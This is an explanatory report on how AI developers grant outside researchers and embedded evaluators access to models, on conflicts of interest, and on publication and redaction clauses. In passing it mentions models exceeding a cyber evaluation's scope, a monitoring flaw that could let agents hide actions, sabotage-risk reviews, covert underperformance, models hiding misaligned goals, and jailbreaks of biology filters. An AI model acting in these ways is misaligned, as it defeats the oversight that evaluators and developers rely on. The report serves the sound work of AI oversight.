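The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, but researchers could not use its route to non-public data until October 29, 2025, because they had to wait for detailed rules. That month, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard for researchers to obtain. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

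Even so, Article 40 limits the company's control over who does the research and what they study, which most AI access programs don't. The company doesn't choose the researcher or her question, and a regulator can penalize it for refusing access. The regulator also checks security once for each project, so the company can't reject a whole field of research on the grounds that an applicant might be careless.

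The Article 40 right of access would need changes before it could help a researcher test a biology filter. It covers data that a platform holds, so a company can often meet a request by opening a database or sending a file. The researcher would need to send many new queries to a running system, at the company's expense, and receive a classifier score for each. A regulator would have to approve both the attack on the filter and the release of the scores, and somebody would have to decide who could read any dangerous answers.

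## Who gets selected

AI developers nearly always decide which researchers get access to their models, and rejected applicants may never learn why. Under the EU's rules for online platforms, by contrast, a regulator decides which researchers get access.

### From country to personal contact

The first filter is location. OpenAI and Anthropic give free credits only to researchers in countries where the companies offer their models. Researchers in other countries can't buy credits either, whereas applicants rejected for other reasons can. This may weaken the research, because models' safeguards have often failed in less widely spoken languages, and some of the people best placed to find those failures may live where the models are unavailable.

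OpenAI requires an active affiliation with a university, another research organization, or a nonprofit that does research, and it checks that the applicant and the institution are genuine. OpenAI says it is especially interested in researchers with limited financial and institutional resources, but unaffiliated people don't qualify, however skilled they are, so the preference mainly helps researchers at poorly funded institutions. Anthropic's published rules don't include an affiliation requirement.

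Both companies then consider the topic. OpenAI's program covers responsible deployment, risk reduction and effects on society, while Anthropic limits its credits to safety and alignment topics it considers high priority. A sociologist studying how chatbots affect students would therefore have a better chance at OpenAI. Our researcher's work on the biology filter is clearly about safety, but Anthropic directs jailbreak specialists to its bug bounty.

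Anthropic presumably rejects many eligible applicants at this stage, because it receives thousands of applications a month and sometimes thousands in a week. It replies only to those it accepts, so applicants who hear nothing after the monthly review have to conclude that they were rejected. Reading 2,000 applications at ten minutes each would take about 333 hours, or roughly a month's work for two full-time employees, so it is understandable that a free program doesn't also reply to everyone. But rejected applicants can't tell whether the problem was their topic, their team or the competition, and even a one-word reason would help them decide what to change before they apply again.

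Neither company mentions references or a minimum publication record in its published answers to applicants. Both might well influence a reviewer comparing hundreds of similar proposals, but outsiders can't check. Some programs that offer deeper access openly consider an applicant's track record. Anthropic's program for security teams, for example, considers an applicant's record of finding flaws. Security vetting is also stricter for deeper access. OpenAI examines laboratories' biosafety controls before it relaxes its biology filters, and it must approve each member of Transluce's team.

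Personal contact matters most for the permission our researcher needs, because only an Anthropic employee can start the process of exempting her account. This favors a doctoral student whose supervisor knows someone at the company over an equally able student without such a contact. Anthropic reserves its unreleased models for "a very limited number" of testing partnerships, which are separate from the credit program.

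### Invitation-only access

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment as work for trusted experts whom the company invites. Some organizations are selected repeatedly. METR and Apollo Research were among the organizations that tested o3 in 2025, and both became embedded assessors at OpenAI in 2026. METR's *Featured Research* lists six partnership projects between October 2025 and August 2026, and four of them were with Anthropic alone.

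Researchers complained about this in a 2024 open letter for a safe harbor, well before embedded evaluation began. They wrote that only a fairly small group chosen by the companies had legal permission to test their models, according to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI*. The group now has much deeper access, but it is still small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the whole field of evaluation consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide.

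Short notice also limits who can take part. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A nonprofit with full-time testers can drop its other work for that, but a professor with classes to teach and students to supervise usually can't.

An organization also has to accept the developer's terms. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four, after reducing the scope of its work. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators that says 20 business days are often necessary. An evaluator that insisted on 20 days might not have tested Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

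### What is known about recipients

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish who receives its research credits, what share of applications it accepts, or how recipients break down by country or institution. Applicants therefore can't estimate their chances, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's stated preference for researchers with few resources affects its choices. The recipients of Amazon's research awards, by contrast, are public.

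Papers that thank a developer for credits identify some of the recipients. Masakhane's tests of models in African languages, for example, show that OpenAI has supported at least some work outside the richest institutions. But a list compiled from acknowledgements would leave out rejected applicants and recipients who never finished their projects. No public survey of applicants seems to cover these groups.

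OpenAI's account of its GPT-4 testers is still the best description of an invited group. OpenAI acknowledged that the group skewed towards English-speaking Western countries and people with advanced degrees. The account is several years old and describes people OpenAI had approached, so it may be a poor guide to who gets credits.

### The choice of Accenture

The public knows much more about the embedded evaluators, because the companies announce them by name. That has made their selection easier to dispute.

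Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards under the agreement Anthropic announced on September 18, 2026. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Accenture and Anthropic have been commercial partners since at least December 2025, when Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large companies adopt Claude. About 30,000 Accenture employees were to receive training on Claude. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation addressed the possible conflict of interest.

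On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on embedded evaluators. It set three minimum conditions for the organizations that do this work:

- frontier AI companies should not own or govern them;
- they should have no other significant commercial business with those companies;
- they should accept no payment or reward that depends on what they find.

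The number of signatories later passed 200, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

Accenture plainly fails the second condition because it earns money by helping businesses use Claude. If its subsidiary Faculty found that Claude's safeguards were easy to defeat, it would be reporting a fault in a product that Accenture promotes to clients. This is a larger problem than Anthropic's direct payment for the evaluation, and it would remain even if the fee were fixed. The letter rules out only payment that depends on the findings.

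Anthropic's own standards make the choice of Accenture harder to defend. In October, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it set out four requirements for embedded evaluators: deep expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, freedom to publish, and independence, meaning no stake in Anthropic and no financial or operational dependence on it. Anthropic might argue that Accenture isn't dependent on it because Accenture is large and has many other clients, but that argument would be weaker for the part of Accenture built around Claude.

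Anthropic said it chose Accenture because the company knows how businesses and governments use AI and would bring that perspective to the evaluation, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The arrangement isn't exclusive, and Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. Accenture can also afford far more staff than most nonprofits. These are good reasons to have Faculty look for flaws, but the public would have more reason to trust a favourable report from another evaluator.

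### Ties without payment

METR has no comparable commercial arrangement, but critics have questioned its independence too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI let it access and use their models for free.

METR has disclosed more about its ties to AI companies than most organizations would. In one report, it said that it works in a shared research center that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It also acknowledged that free usage and access to unreleased models gave it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills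 a project needs against possible bias.

The letter's three conditions would not exclude METR, because they concern ownership, business and payment. A ban on personal ties would be much harder to satisfy. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on AI evaluation for the government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. In a field this small, it makes more sense to disclose friendships and keep the people involved off particular projects than to disqualify whole organizations.

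An evaluator also has a reason to please a developer that might buy it. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests, however, that Goodfire's owners have aims other than a sale.

| Evaluator and developer | Known ties | Who pays for the assessment | Result under the letter's conditions |
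|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Joint business group | Anthropic | Fails on commercial business |
| METR at Anthropic | Free access and usage; personal relationships | METR | No clear breach |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Reported takeover interest; findings mainly for OpenAI's staff | Unclear | Depends on whether the work counts as commercial |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Free computing and equipment | Transluce, apart from those costs | No clear breach |

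### Rules on conflicts of interest

OpenAI said in September that developers and assessors should disclose their conflicts of interest. Evaluators that have adopted AEF-1 already answer questions about their own conflicts. Disclosure lets readers judge a report, but it doesn't remove the conflict or establish when a tie should disqualify an evaluator.

A stricter rule would be a cooling-off period, which could stop former employees from assessing a company for some time after leaving, or stop evaluators from taking a job there soon after a favourable report. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced one for embedded evaluators. It might matter, since more than a third of Anthropic's past research fellows later joined the company, and embedded evaluators could hope to do the same. But it would shrink the small pool of qualified people, so a period of several years could do more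 harm than good.

According to Reuters, the developers have also discussed a proposal to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, because the companies fear that staff might carry secrets to a rival. A large evaluator could assign separate teams if the rule applied only to individuals, but a rule covering whole organizations would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and each company would lose an evaluator that can compare it with its main competitor.

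Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that the milder version can work. The six people from METR inside Anthropic keep their work separate even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. Anthropic also withholds a few kinds of information from them, including its models' architecture, because evaluators may work for several developers.

### The case for a few known partners

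Developers have sound reasons to be selective about the deepest access. Each new partner could leak dangerous findings or trade secrets, and the developer's staff must supervise its work. Expertise is also scarce. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. An inexperienced team might miss this and publish a falsely reassuring result.

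Familiarity with a company's methods also saves time. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it moved into the company's offices, so its staff didn't have to start by learning how Anthropic assesses danger.

Tests of hacking ability add a safety concern. On August 3, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber evaluation in some cases. Because this happened at one of the best-funded institutes in the world, a developer has reason to hesitate before giving the same models to a small university lab. But it also shows that an experienced partner doesn't make such a test safe.

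The weakness of relying on known partners is that an organization usually needs access to show that it deserves access. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving new evaluators less access at first, while they show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. SecureBio first published a pilot review of one of the company's risk reports and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and broader publication rights, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This is a sensible way to build trust, but Anthropic still decides who gets the first small project.

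Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organizations control oversight. According to ITPro, OpenAI plans to keep working with several outside groups that have different expertise and approaches.

### Selection by a neutral body

Even a company with good intentions may prefer evaluators who are easy to work with, and readers of a favourable report can't tell whether that influenced who was selected. Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. A neutral body that chose the evaluators could remove much of this doubt, but it would have to settle who is qualified, who examines which company, and who pays.

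Anthropic has endorsed changing only who pays for embedded evaluation, saying the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". That would remove the problem of Anthropic paying Accenture, but Anthropic could still choose Accenture.

Fathom has promoted laws under which "independent verification organizations" would check AI companies' work. Official approval could establish which organizations are qualified. But if developers could then pick any approved organization, they would have a reason to pick a lenient one, and evaluators would have a reason to become known for leniency. This could be avoided if a neutral body assigned evaluators to companies.

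The US AI Safety Institute has selected Scale AI as an evaluator to help develop tests and run them for developers of any size, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. The government would help create the tests without building its own testing facilities. But developers take part voluntarily and choose whether to share their results with the institute, so this example shows very little about how to examine an unwilling company.

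Under the EU's rules for platform data, someone other than the platform chooses which researchers get access. An outside body could do the same for AI. It could check a researcher's identity, her university's security and her plan for handling dangerous answers, then send one approval to several developers, so that she would no longer need a personal contact at each company.

Such a body would need technical staff who understood the models, and it could be slow to start, as the EU's platform rules were. It could also face political pressure, as the US center's recent troubles suggest. The developer's staff would still have to exempt our researcher's account and let her see the filter's scores, so the number of projects would depend partly on how many people the company assigned to this work.

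## Publication rights and developer review clauses

Researchers who get special access to a model usually have to sign a contract that may limit what they can publish. Many of these contracts contain a developer review clause, which lets the company see, delay, redact or approve a publication.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. Most of the contracts are private, so the public knows their terms mainly from what evaluators are allowed and choose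 to disclose.

### Confidentiality and the FrontierMath case

A confidentiality clause stops the researcher from revealing what the company shares with her in private, such as training methods, customers' data or plans for an unreleased model. Whether she can publish her own measurements depends on how the agreement defines "confidential". She can if the definition covers only what the company tells her, but not if it covers everything she learns under the agreement. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Combined with a broad definition, that term would let the company block publication of the results.

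The relationship between an evaluator and a developer can itself be secret. METR's confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels and covers relationships with AI companies and funding, as well as access to models.

The best-known dispute over this kind of secrecy concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the work, but the contract barred Epoch from saying so until about December 20, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a record score of about 25% on the problems. Epoch then disclosed the funding in its paper. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, acknowledged that the contract had also kept Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's access to much of the dataset. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote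 the problems, many of whom had not known about OpenAI's role.

Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and it was holding back a separate set to check scores. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But for about six weeks, readers had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had seen the problems its models were tested on. The secrecy may have hidden OpenAI's interest in mathematics from competitors. It did not protect safety or anyone's privacy, and it kept contributors from making an informed choice about whom they were working for.

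### Review, redaction and approval

A review period gives the developer time to read a draft before publication. The developer can catch secrets included by accident and correct mistakes, which also helps the evaluator. But review can also delay publication. A report on a new model loses much of its value if it appears after the next model has replaced it, and a developer that never finishes its review effectively blocks publication. METR gave Anthropic one report for publication review on March 4, 2026, and published it on March 12. OpenAI has the right to see Transluce's report in advance, but Transluce's announced terms set no deadline for OpenAI's response.

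Redaction is narrower, because the company removes only particular passages. Anthropic's redactions of METR's work are limited to areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "intellectual property and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, including how often a safeguard fails, so OpenAI could object to far more than Anthropic can.

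An evaluator may therefore be free to publish a conclusion but not the evidence for it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes Apollo's agreement in roughly these terms. But OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo, or redact its reports, merely because a finding is unfavourable. That promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because a company would seldom give embarrassment as its reason. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies also told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

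A right of approval gives the developer the most power, since the developer can block the whole report. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. Anthropic had a similar power over METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's own report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. According to METR, Anthropic had a general veto over publication because the two organizations were still piloting the process. METR wants Anthropic's review to cover only redactions in future.

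Anthropic had a veto over METR's review but let serious criticism through. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. It also criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 people surveyed had first said that such a replacement was already possible or likely within three months, and all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. Readers can't tell from published reports how often a company uses a veto, because the reports it blocks aren't among them.

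Companies can also influence a report without removing any conclusion. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that when OpenAI prepared the final report on the Hugging Face incident, it changed the structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions had survived, but many readers look only at the opening pages of a long report, so an alarming result can lose much of its force if it is moved to an appendix.

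### Delays for unfixed flaws

Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret while the company fixes it, because publishing it before users are protected would help attackers. The 2024 safe harbor proposal set the usual limit at 90 days. A delay clause becomes a way to suppress a finding when it has no time limit or continues after the fix.

METR and Redwood Research finished testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents on August 11, 2026, and published 72 days later, on October 22. One flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A contract could give evaluators a few days to test the fixes before publication.

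The wait before publication can also be longer than the repair requires. US government testers worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and the company fixed the two flaws they found within one business day, but its public account is dated September 12. The delay may have an ordinary explanation, such as the time two organizations need to agree on a text, but it seems longer than users' safety required.

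Jailbreaks are harder to handle than ordinary software flaws because a developer may block one attack and leave similar ones working. A fixed disclosure deadline could then expire while the danger remained. The best compromise is probably to publish the result without the method. A researcher could report the share of questions on which a biology filter failed, and withhold the prompts for as long as they work. The bug bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI don't allow even that without the company's consent.

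### Feedback, training bans and termination

Some clauses can limit a study before there is a draft to review. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), which applied to safety researchers testing o3-mini and other forthcoming models, contain several. They include no clause on publication or confidentiality, but they supplemented OpenAI's ordinary Business Terms, so researchers were not necessarily free to publish whatever they liked.

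Researchers didn't have to give OpenAI feedback, but OpenAI could use whatever they gave it without restriction. This protects the company from later claims that it improved a model with someone else's idea. It doesn't stop anyone from publishing, but it can weaken the published result. Suppose a researcher reports 200 prompts that make a model fail, and the company trains the model on them. The model may then pass all 200, making her paper look out of date when it is published, even if the model still fails on similar prompts. She can guard against this by keeping part of her test set private, which she is allowed to do because feedback is optional.

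The early access terms also prohibited using a model's outputs to train another model. Developers want this rule because a competitor could otherwise copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. But a robustness researcher might want to train a small classifier on jailbroken replies so that it can recognize them, or train a small model to reproduce a flaw so that she can study it more closely. The terms made no exception for either. They also banned attempts to extract OpenAI's technology, which would probably have ruled out a study like the one in which Carlini and colleagues recovered the hidden dimension of OpenAI's models. Both rules prevent some research from being done at all, so there are no findings to suppress.

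Finally, OpenAI could read prompts and replies to enforce the terms, and could withdraw any feature without notice. A company needs a power like this in case the wrong person gets access to an account or an unfinished model turns out to be dangerous. But for a researcher, losing access halfway through a study can be nearly as bad as losing the right to publish. She may be able to report the 6,000 queries she has run, but she can't run another control experiment if a referee asks for one.

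A better rule might be for research contracts to guarantee that access for evaluation and safety work continues during a commercial dispute. In 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools, which Anthropic said broke its ban on using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI called its use of Claude standard industry practice. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that the cutoff came shortly after the companies had tested each other's models with some safeguards reduced. Anthropic said it would still allow access for evaluation and safety work, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*.

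### Using what employees say

Embedded evaluators can learn things from staff that aren't in any document. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, bars Apollo from publishing information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo asks OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI gives one, Apollo can use the information. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in monitoring records it has permission to read, and publish if it finds proof there. Without proof, it can say only that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

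The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can misremember or describe another team's work that they don't fully understand, and they would soon stop talking to evaluators if every casual remark might appear in a report. But it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm the claims most likely to embarrass it. Asking OpenAI to confirm a claim may also reveal who made it, since only a few people may have known about the monitoring system and Apollo mostly talks to staff on an approved list.

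METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR used interviews to check Anthropic's official answers against what staff believed. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that its assessment depended on, much like one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to covertly underperform on dangerous tasks. Anthropic answered in writing. METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, and Anthropic called for volunteers, whom METR could contact privately.

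METR had done only one interview by the time it finished, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, but interviewing staff gives a company a reason to answer carefully, because it doesn't know what they will say.

### The right to disclose limits

When a company restricts a report, the evaluator can still tell readers about the restriction. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency", which means disclosing what the evaluator asked to see, what the company refused, whether the company redacted the report, and how much this affected the conclusions.

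Transluce has negotiated fairly strong publication rights. It can report which requests OpenAI declined and say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard. It can appeal redactions in the same way as refusals of access, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report. The committee isn't an outside body, but its access means that the managers whose work the report examines won't be the only people who can read it in full.

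METR and Redwood had much weaker publication rights after testing OpenAI's monitoring. They gave OpenAI their full 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything from the summary. METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

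Letting evaluators report that a developer made redactions exposes very little secret information, since "OpenAI removed a passage about monitoring" reveals almost nothing about how the monitoring works. It also gives the developer a reason to redact sparingly, because each redaction may attract attention. But it can't replace the missing evidence. An evaluator who writes that a redaction mattered usually can't explain why, so readers have to decide how much to worry based on the evaluator's reputation.

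### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

An evaluator who has read the full text can go further and assess the redactions themselves. Anthropic asked METR to do this for its 2025 report on sabotage risk, and METR did it again for Opus 4.6, using the same four criteria:

- what the redactions covered and how extensive they were;
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave for them in public;
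- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
- whether any of them bore on METR's own disagreements with the report.

The 2025 redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how successive models differed, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be confident that the rest of the text was intact. In each case, METR thought publishing the redacted text would have added little to transparency or safety and might have helped competitors.

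Anthropic had redacted its estimate of how much more effective computing power went into training Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and some details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed. METR found that both affected its judgment of what the models could do. METR accepted that Anthropic should keep the details private but asked it to summarize them, and the final report stated that METR had received this information. METR couldn't directly verify the computing estimate.

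The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR agreed that publishing any of the five passages would have cost Anthropic something without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also had some criticisms:

- One passage that Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive.
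- The label on the safety redaction should have mentioned operational security as well.
- Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost.

METR said the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions. But readers learned that an outsider had compared the labels with the redacted text and found one of them inaccurate, an assurance that a company could hardly provide about itself.

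Anthropic also reviewed METR's own text and made no changes to the 2025 review. In 2026, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training. METR said neither process affected its main conclusions.

A larger gap in the method is information that never entered the report, because readers can see a redaction but not an omission. METR received facts about Opus 4.6 in private messages and didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published each of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* leaves the same question open. METR also dropped or softened some of its criticisms because of private explanations, which readers have to take on trust.

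Private evidence can still improve a public report. In 2025 Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. This matters because a model penalized for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but questioning them made the public report more accurate.

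### The terms side by side

The known terms vary a great deal, even between evaluators working for the same company.

| Arrangement | Company's control over publication | What the evaluator may say about limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early access, 2024 | None in the early access terms; Business Terms also applied | Not mentioned |
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | Review and approval | Disclosed that approval was necessary |
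| METR on Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Review, which led to no changes | Disclosed the review and judged Anthropic's redactions |
| METR on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redactions and a general veto | Could say whether redactions had occurred |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Broad public summary only, with redactions | Could not independently disclose redactions |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio | Approval | Unclear |
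| Anthropic's upper two tiers, including METR | Redactions, but no approval | Can publicly challenge redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Redactions, including of evidence; attestation for what staff say | Can explain the effect of redactions and report refused attestations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Redactions; no results on internal-only models | Can report refused requests and restrictions that affected conclusions |

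For its other 2026 project, a study inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR first prepared a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. This lets companies control which non-public facts are released while leaving the argument to the evaluator. It works only if the companies release enough facts to support the argument.

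An evaluator can avoid developer review by testing a released model without any agreement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels its early 2025 evaluations of two DeepSeek models as done without company involvement. DeepSeek had no contractual right to see the reports before publication, but METR also had no private answers from DeepSeek.

### One unfavourable finding under two contracts

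Suppose our researcher finds that a company's biology filter catches 98 of 100 dangerous test questions in English but only 55 of 100 in another language. An internal memo also shows that the company knew about the weakness and released the model anyway to avoid a delay.

Anthropic's bug bounty has some of the strictest terms. A participant wouldn't see the memo, so she would have only the two figures. If she reported the weakness and the company repaired it ten days later, she would still need permission to publish, because the agreement covers details of the classifiers and any jailbreak, including ones that Anthropic has fixed. If the company refused or didn't reply, she could say only that she took part in the program. The company might announce that it had improved the filter's coverage of other languages. That would be true, but the public would never learn that the filter had been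 missing nearly half of the questions in one of them.

METR's current terms at Anthropic are about the loosest that any embedded evaluator has disclosed. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, so under these terms the researcher could publish both figures without approval. The figures aren't customer data, legal advice or a description of the model's architecture, so Anthropic would have no obvious ground for removing them. She would probably choose to withhold the test questions, and perhaps the name of the language, until the company had fixed the filter.

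She might still have to leave out the memo. If a company lawyer had written it to give legal advice, it would probably be privileged, and privileged information is off limits even to METR. If she knew of it anyway and Anthropic redacted her reference to it, she could publicly object to the redaction but couldn't reveal what it hid. Readers would learn that the filter was weak but not that anyone had known, which is arguably the more serious part of the finding.

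OpenAI's recent agreements fall somewhere in between. If the researcher had heard the story from an employee rather than read it in a memo, Apollo's terms would require an attestation or independent proof. Under Transluce's terms, she could not publish anything about the weakness if it affected only a model OpenAI uses internally.

### Reasons for review, and clauses that exceed them

Developers have good reasons to read reports before publication. Evaluators with wide access learn things that competitors would pay for, and Reuters reports that one measure under discussion is having employees watch them work. Reports can also contain customers' information or details that would help someone make a weapon. In 2025, METR called review "a reasonable expectation" given the sensitivity of what Anthropic had shared. METR's informal understanding was that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not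 to approve its conclusions about safety.

These reasons justify a short review with a deadline, redactions in named categories, and a delay while the company fixes a dangerous flaw. They don't justify letting the company change a report's tone or emphasis, or giving it a general veto, since a company that can remove every secret from a report doesn't need the power to block it.

Anthropic says it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. Inexperience is a reasonable concern, particularly with SecureBio, because a careless sentence about biological weapons could be dangerous. But Anthropic could use a strict redaction clause to remove such a sentence. Approval also covers the report's conclusions, and it applies to the evaluators least able to resist pressure because they aren't yet established.

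A ban on disclosing redactions is even harder to defend. OpenAI said in its November announcement that public reporting by independent assessors can give people "a clearer view" of how companies manage risks, according to ITPro. That view is less clear if readers can't tell which parts of a report the company removed. Permanent secrecy about fully repaired flaws has the same problem, as does secrecy about who paid for a test.

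The restriction on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to judge. Such results could reveal an unannounced product or show competitors how far ahead OpenAI is. But some of the gravest risks arise while a company is using a model internally, as the Hugging Face incident showed, and OpenAI may never release the model. A time limit would serve both interests. Transluce could publish when OpenAI released the model, or after perhaps six months if it didn't, when the secret would probably have lost most of its commercial value.

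## How dependence on permission affects independence

A researcher whose contract lets her publish freely may still have reasons to hold back. She may need the developer's permission or credits for her next study, or hope to work for the developer one day. These pressures are much harder to observe than a redaction.

The best evidence comes from older fields. Medical researchers have compared thousands of trials with and without company funding, and a professor spent three years watching academics work with Meta on studies of the 2020 US election. The evidence for AI is mostly individual cases and evaluators' own accounts, so some kinds of influence are documented while others are only plausible.

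### Losing access

Evaluators know that a developer could turn down their next request, so developers seldom need to threaten them. Some access has been so informal that no agreement governed it. A participant in the discussion of *Model access for third-parties* recalled that around 2023, outsiders could get GPT-4's base model, the version before OpenAI trained it as an assistant, by sending a Slack message. The participant said that access to non-public models had since become much harder to get and might now need government approval.

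Developers have withdrawn or withheld access from partners. Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access to Claude in 2025, and it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute first. There is no sign that a critical report caused either decision, and there seems to be no public case of a developer withdrawing access in retaliation for such a report.

Social media researchers lost access on a wider scale. In 2023, Twitter, now X, ended the free data access that many academics relied on, and in August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. Friendly and critical researchers both lost access, so these closures are evidence that research is fragile when it depends on a company's permission, but not that companies retaliate against critics.

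Fear of losing access can affect what evaluators say even if nobody loses access. In the 2026 forum discussion, someone asked whether METR could say publicly that it lacked a version of Claude Fable 5 without the filters on AI research. A METR employee replied that they could probably share some things but didn't remember the exact policy. The employee guessed that METR would normally describe its access in its report on a model. Before a release, the employee expected METR to complain privately to the company, and to tell the government if the missing access meant it couldn't rule out an imminent catastrophe.

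Other participants suggested reasons for an evaluator to keep quiet. Disclosing special access might attract hackers or lead other groups to pester the developer for the same terms. One person found the second reason convincing because evaluators were "relying solely on [developers'] goodwill". Another couldn't see why safety researchers were making the companies' arguments for them, since a company can easily ignore a request. Someone then stated that Apollo didn't have the unfiltered model, although another participant had thought Apollo couldn't discuss such things.

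These were a few people on a forum, and the METR employee stressed that they didn't personally run evaluations. Still, some participants were ready to protect the developers from inconvenience, though no contract required it.

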